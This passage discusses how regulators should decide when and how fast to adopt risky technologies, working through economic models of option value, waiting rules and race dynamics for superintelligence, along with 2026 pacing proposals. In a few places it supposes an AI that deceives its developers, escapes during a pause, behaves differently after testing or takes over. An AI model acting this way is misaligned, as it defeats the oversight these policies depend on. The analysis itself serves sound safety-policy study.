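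Critics of a technology should have to describe a credible route to serious harm before the burden of proof passes to its developer. Hopster, a philosopher who studies how plausible a threat must be to justify precautions, notes that not every "dreamed-up catastrophe" warrants them. Anyone proposing a ban should also have to show that it would work and would not create a comparable danger.

How much proof to require depends on the stakes. Suppose a technology would bring 100 units of benefit if it is safe. If it would do 25 units of net harm if dangerous, going ahead has a positive expected value as long as the chance of danger is below 100 ÷ (100 + 25), or 80%, so critics should have to show that the danger is likely. If it would do 9,900 units of net harm, the chance must be below 100 ÷ (100 + 9,900), or 1%, and the developer should have to show that the chance is that low. Embryo selection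 at its present scale is closer to the first case, and superintelligence is closer to the second.

Regulators should say in advance what evidence would be enough to permit an enhancement, because a burden of proof that no evidence could meet amounts to a permanent ban. People who want governments to wait for evidence before acting should likewise say which findings would persuade them that action is needed. Otherwise they can call every finding short of a catastrophe inconclusive, which the Rio Declaration was meant to prevent.

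## Deciding when and how fast to proceed

Unless decision-makers rule out a technology permanently, they must choose when to start and how fast to proceed. Waiting deprives people of the benefits, but it may prevent an irreversible mistake.

### When waiting pays

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed this trade-off in 1974. Arrow and Fisher considered projects such as building on unspoiled land, which people can postpone but not reverse. If more information is coming, a positive expected value is not enough to justify such a project, because going ahead removes the chance to act on that information. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value".

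Suppose a technology has a 60% chance of being worth +100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100. Waiting ten years would lower the benefit from 100 to 90, because some people would miss out on it.

- Launch now: 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = +20
- Wait, find out which it is, and launch only if it is good: 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 0 = +54
- Wait, find out nothing, and launch anyway: 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 100 = +14

Waiting is the best choice only if people learn something in the meantime and cannot undo a launch. If developers could withdraw a harmful technology after only 10 units of damage, launching now would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = +56.

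### Learning by waiting and learning by using

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy in which every industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case some of the industries that adopted it will be unable to switch back, as schools might be unable to stop pupils using AI. Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the chance that one is coming. If that chance starts at 50%, and such a disaster would have about a 10% chance of striking each year, it falls to 27% after ten years without one and 12% after twenty.

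The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the industries in which a disaster would do the least damage and extending to others as confidence grows. Private firms adopt it faster than this because they would bear only part of the damage. A regulator could slow them with a different tax for each industry, or keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

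More surprisingly, the model implies that after some date, adoption should be slower if the technology improves faster. The damage from a disaster grows with the technology's power, and when growth is rapid, most of the benefits come far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small share of them. This weakens the common argument that we should hurry to adopt a technology because it is more promising. But the benefits in the model are economic output, which people can still enjoy after a delay, whereas a delayed cure doesn't help those who die before it arrives.

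Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the technology's harms at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that the best rate of adoption depends heavily on this assumption. If harms appear only through use, society learns little about them by waiting.

Suppose that using an AI system for one period brings 10 units of benefit and, if the system is harmful, 30 units of damage. A regulator who puts the chance of harm at 45% expects to lose 3.5 units in the first period (10 − 0.45 × 30). But the regulator will learn from widespread use whether the system is harmful. If it is not, which has a 55% chance, the regulator keeps it and gains another 10 units in the second period. That adds 5.5 units to the expected value, so allowing the system in the first period is worth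 2 units overall.

The argument is weaker if nobody can reverse adoption. The same regulator would then not adopt the system at all. A regulator who put the chance of harm at 35% would start with a little under half of full use and expand if no harm appeared.

Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can observe and respond to. His argument is much weaker for superintelligence, because its first clear harm might be a catastrophe. People can still learn from using weaker systems, though, if the lessons carry over to stronger ones.

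Researchers can learn about embryo selection from sibling studies without any new births, but they can discover unexpected side effects only in children born after selection or editing. This is a reason to start small. If a side effect harms one child in 100, a trial of 300 children has a 95% chance of including at least one case. If parents had three million such children before anyone checked, 30,000 would be harmed. However, starting small is slow because some effects appear only in adults.

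### How long to wait

For superintelligence, another reason to wait is that safety research might make it less dangerous. Damon Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom describes as minimalist, gives a rule for when to stop waiting. Let m be the background hazard rate, the chance per year of a disaster while superintelligence is unavailable. Let r be the chance that a launch now would be catastrophic, and suppose research lowers r at a steady proportional rate k. Waiting a little longer then has two effects on the chance of reaching a successful launch, each stated per year:

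- It loses m × (1 − r), the chance that disaster strikes first, multiplied by the chance that the launch would have succeeded.
- It gains k × r, the fall in the launch risk.

Waiting pays as long as the gain is larger. The two are equal when

r = m ÷ (m + k),

and that is the time to launch. If the risk starts at r₀, it takes ln(r₀ ÷ r) ÷ k years to fall to that level.

Suppose the risk starts at 30% and k is 0.2, so research removes about 18% of the remaining risk each year. Someone who cares about the survival of people now alive might set m at 2.5%, since the average person has about 40 years left. The launch should then come when the risk reaches 0.025 ÷ 0.225 = 11%, after 5 years. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would include only extinction from other causes in m. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, the launch should wait until the risk is 0.5%, which takes about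 20 years.

People who agree on every fact can still disagree by 15 years about when to launch, depending on whether they prioritize the average person or humanity as a whole. Waiting 5 years raises an average person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 70% to 79%, but waiting 20 years would lower it to 60%. For humanity, the chance of success is 88% with a 5-year wait and 97% with a 20-year wait.

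The speed of safety research matters too:

| k, the rate at which launch risk falls | Wait if m is 2.5% (individual deaths) | Wait if m is 0.1% (extinction) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | 55 years |
| 0.1 | 4 years | 34 years |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 20 years |
| 0.5 | 4 years | 10 years |
| 1 | 2.5 years | 6 years |

In the middle column, the wait is longest when progress is moderate. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his own, more detailed models.

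The 5-year figure is sensitive to its assumptions. Only about 0.78% of the world's population now dies each year, because so many people are young. Using that rate for m, the wait would be 10 years. It would also be about 10 years if a successful launch only lengthened the average remaining life from 40 years to 60 and the aim were to maximise life expectancy.

The rule also implies a conflict between age groups, because an 80-year-old with ten years left should want a launch at once, while a 20-year-old with sixty years left should want to wait 7 years. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off would generally favour an earlier date, since sick and poor people have less to lose and less time left. But if doctors found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence, almost everyone could wait longer.

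### A late, short pause

In Bostrom's tables, the optimal delay before a launch is usually under ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. Discounting future years of life lengthens the delay, and expecting life to be better after the launch shortens it.

Bostrom's advice changes when safety research progresses at a varying rate. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once a system is ready but not yet deployed, they can study that system and use its abilities in their research. Bostrom then expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years at the earlier pace, and very slow progress after that. He summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A pause is most valuable during the rapid phases, so it should come late and usually last from a few months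 to a few years. In some scenarios, it is even best to speed up the earlier research to reach those phases sooner.

This burst of progress is an assumption, though a reasonable one. The advice also assumes that the finished system is fairly safe until somebody deploys it. If it could deceive its developers or escape during the pause, the months when researchers learned most would also be dangerous.

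Bostrom lists many ways a pause in AI development could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later. An exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes, and a pause meant to be brief could become permanent. Chips and methods could also keep improving during the pause, so AI could advance explosively when it ends. These are only possibilities, but they are a reason to plan, before a pause begins, how it would end.

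### When nobody knows how fast safety improves

The waiting rule depends on k, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research is. Its scenario covers the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. This period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. Both figures are judgements rather than measurements, and come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group.

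The regulator wants to keep two promises. One is a ceiling on the hazard rate of about 4.9% a month, or 1.6% for each of three companies. The other is a deadline, under which no stage of development arrives more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival cannot overtake. Gan shows when they conflict:

1. Without any safety research, the hazard from the final system would be about 57 times the ceiling. Research has to halve it 5.8 times.
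2. If companies put all their computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes. All the halvings would take 17.2 months.
3. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay.
4. Both promises can therefore hold only if research is at least 17.2 ÷ 30 = 57% as productive as assumed.

Even 57% is too optimistic, because companies need some of their computing power to build the AI. Gan proposes that they spend the first year only on safety and then follow their original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so work that would have needed half of it now needs an eighth, and the rest can go to safety research. This plan fulfills both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the original scenario,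 but customers would get no service for 30 months. No plan works below 57%, and it is unknown whether one works between 57% and 69%.

A monthly ceiling on the hazard offers much less protection than it seems to. If the hazard stayed at this ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%. The plan's total risk is far lower because its hazard is well below the ceiling most of the time.

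Slowing down can also increase the danger. Some of the risk comes from each advance in capability, and some from each month a dangerous system runs. If safety research achieves nothing, slower development adds months of exposure without making the system safer. In that case, limiting the computing power for development would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in Gan's scenario.

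Gan's plan puts the pause at the start, whereas Bostrom recommends pausing near the end. The disagreement depends on two facts researchers could investigate: how much more productive safety research becomes with stronger AI, and how much early knowledge remains useful later. If productivity stays constant and all the early knowledge remains useful, the best time for a 12-month pause in Gan's scenario is the beginning. If productivity triples over the 18 months and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time is after 9 months.

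Some protection is possible without delay. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), considers moving computing power from customers to safety research while development continues on schedule. If customers give up 11.5% of the value of their services during the 18 months, the risk falls from 75% to 51%.

A regulator may also be unsure what a company knows or wants. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a company that knows at least as much as the regulator about a technology's dangers and is keener to expand its use. Both can learn by using the technology and by waiting. The regulator caps how far the company may expand in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives. With this cap, society does at least as well on average as if the regulator ran the technology on its own information, whatever the company privately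 knows and however eager it is. No other rule offers a better worst-case guarantee.

The reason is option value. Even a company that is too eager to expand will hold back if it has private evidence that expansion could be a serious mistake, and its caution then benefits everyone. A fixed speed limit would not guarantee this because it would ignore new evidence. The regulator must still work out the best path given its own information, which is the hard part for superintelligence. The model also includes only one company.

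### What rivals change

A company with competitors has more to lose by waiting. If it regards being beaten as at least as bad as a catastrophe, it will add the yearly chance of being beaten to m in the waiting rule. With a launch risk of 30% and k at 0.2, it will launch at once if that sum is above 8.6%.

The following invented example has two companies, which can launch now at a 30% risk of catastrophe or wait a year for the risk to fall to 10%. A catastrophe costs each of them 100 units, whichever one causes it. The first to succeed gains 100, and they share the prize if they launch together. One company's expected results are:

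| | Rival waits | Rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 35 | −30 |
| Company launches now | 40 | 5 |

Launching now is better for each company whatever its rival does, so both launch and get 5, although each would have got 35 if both had waited. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Jones described.

If a rival is going to launch now, a company faces the same 30% risk of catastrophe whether or not it launches too, so the risk does not affect its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when the risk cancels out in this way, the size of the catastrophe does not deter a race.

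That conclusion is too strong when a company can count on its rival to wait. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 300 units instead of 100, a company whose rival waits gets 15 if it also waits and −20 if it launches. Each company would then wait if it were confident that the other would. Inspections that show both are waiting might be enough to keep them waiting, whereas the original example also needs penalties.

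In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can build AI sooner by neglecting safety, and found that more teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, studies how competing firms, or a single planner, would divide resources between speed and safety.

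Governments can make an AI race worse by declaring that they are in one. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that trying to be first encourages countries to lower their safety standards. They want the United States to improve AI safety, alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race that everyone could lose.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

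In July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies asked for help in escaping this dilemma. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary. Even a single company can pause training briefly, as *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports OpenAI did after a security breach involving the AI platform Hugging Face. The article also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said society may need time to adapt to new capabilities.

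The AI Futures Project's international plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Semafor describes it as a temporary pause in advanced AI research by the United States and China, while Rodriguez and Cox describe it as roughly a decade of slower and more open development. The plan has a target date, unlike a ban that lasts until developers prove safety.

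In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out what the United States could do alone. It has four options, which the group would mostly introduce in order of difficulty:

- Pause improvements to the most capable models, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Reserve minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would publish the safety work, so that they could not secretly use that share to get ahead.
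- Let companies use only older models, perhaps those at least nine months old, to help with AI research. The group suggests choosing either this option or the minimum shares.
- Cap the risk each company may create, for example at 1% a month, as judged by independent assessors.

The group considers a well-run cap on risk the best option because it would reward companies for making AI safer as well as for slowing down. But companies would press the assessors for low risk estimates, and a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. The other options are cruder but easier to check.

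The proposal relies on the American lead over China. The group puts that lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. In its example, using that year well would cut the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. That is still far above most of the break-even thresholds for extinction, though below Bostrom's 97%. The group presents this reduction as what the United States might achieve alone, and expects an international agreement to provide much more time.

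Dario Amodei made a similar case in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By Gan's account, he argues that slower progress could provide a year or two for safety research and testing, and that today's models make safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago. In an essay that June, he had warned that early government action was at least a year behind the technology. His support matters because his company would have to slow down. But a regulator would need to measure how much more productive today's models make safety research before relying on Gan's plan.

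The AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing should start by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. The members disagree about whether to start now, but all favour trying milder measures immediately, such as reserving 5–20% of computing power for safety.

### Writing the stopping conditions in advance

A decision-maker who waits until a crisis to choose a stopping point will face pressure to continue from investors, rivals and voters. IFP, an American think tank, therefore proposes "if-then" pacing. Officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks, set thresholds for them, and encourage companies that cross a threshold to redirect resources.

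*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) adds that both technical staff and managers should be able to call an emergency pause. Developers would also have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage. Combined with the lessons about how pauses go wrong, this suggests that a stopping condition should specify:

- the trigger, which should be something people can measure;
- what has to stop, and what may continue;
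- who decides, and who can call a halt in an emergency;
- what evidence would allow work to resume;
- when somebody will review the decision, so that a pause does not become permanent by neglect.

A regulator can use probabilities to choose the trigger for halting heritable editing. Suppose a serious condition normally affects 1 child in 1,000. The regulator could halt editing if at least two of the first 300 edited children develop it. This rule has about a 4% chance of halting editing if editing is harmless, and a 98% chance if editing raises the rate to 1 in 50.

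Bostrom shows that it is better to launch superintelligence when a condition is met than on a fixed date. In one of his models, the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, so the average is 50%. Researchers run repeated tests, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. If we ignore safety work between tests, one pass lowers the average estimate to 20%, two lower it to 12% and three to 9%. A decision-maker who would launch at 11%, as in the earlier example, could require three passes in a row. After a single failure, it would take nine passes to reach the same level. As with any safety test, this works only if the system behaves the same way after testing.

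OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already use conditions of this kind. They identify dangerous capabilities, such as help with building biological weapons, and link them to safeguards. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite all three as signs that the companies want time to develop protective measures. The frameworks are less reliable as stopping conditions because each company writes its own, judges whether it has met the conditions and can revise them. A company that fears losing to a rival has a reason to revise them just when they would require it to stop. Independent assessors and a legal duty to comply would make that harder.

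The trigger also has to come early enough. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree that AI has fully automated software engineering, it may already have passed more dangerous milestones. If officials need six months to confirm a result and enforce a halt, they should set the trigger at a level that AI is likely to reach at least six months before the danger begins.
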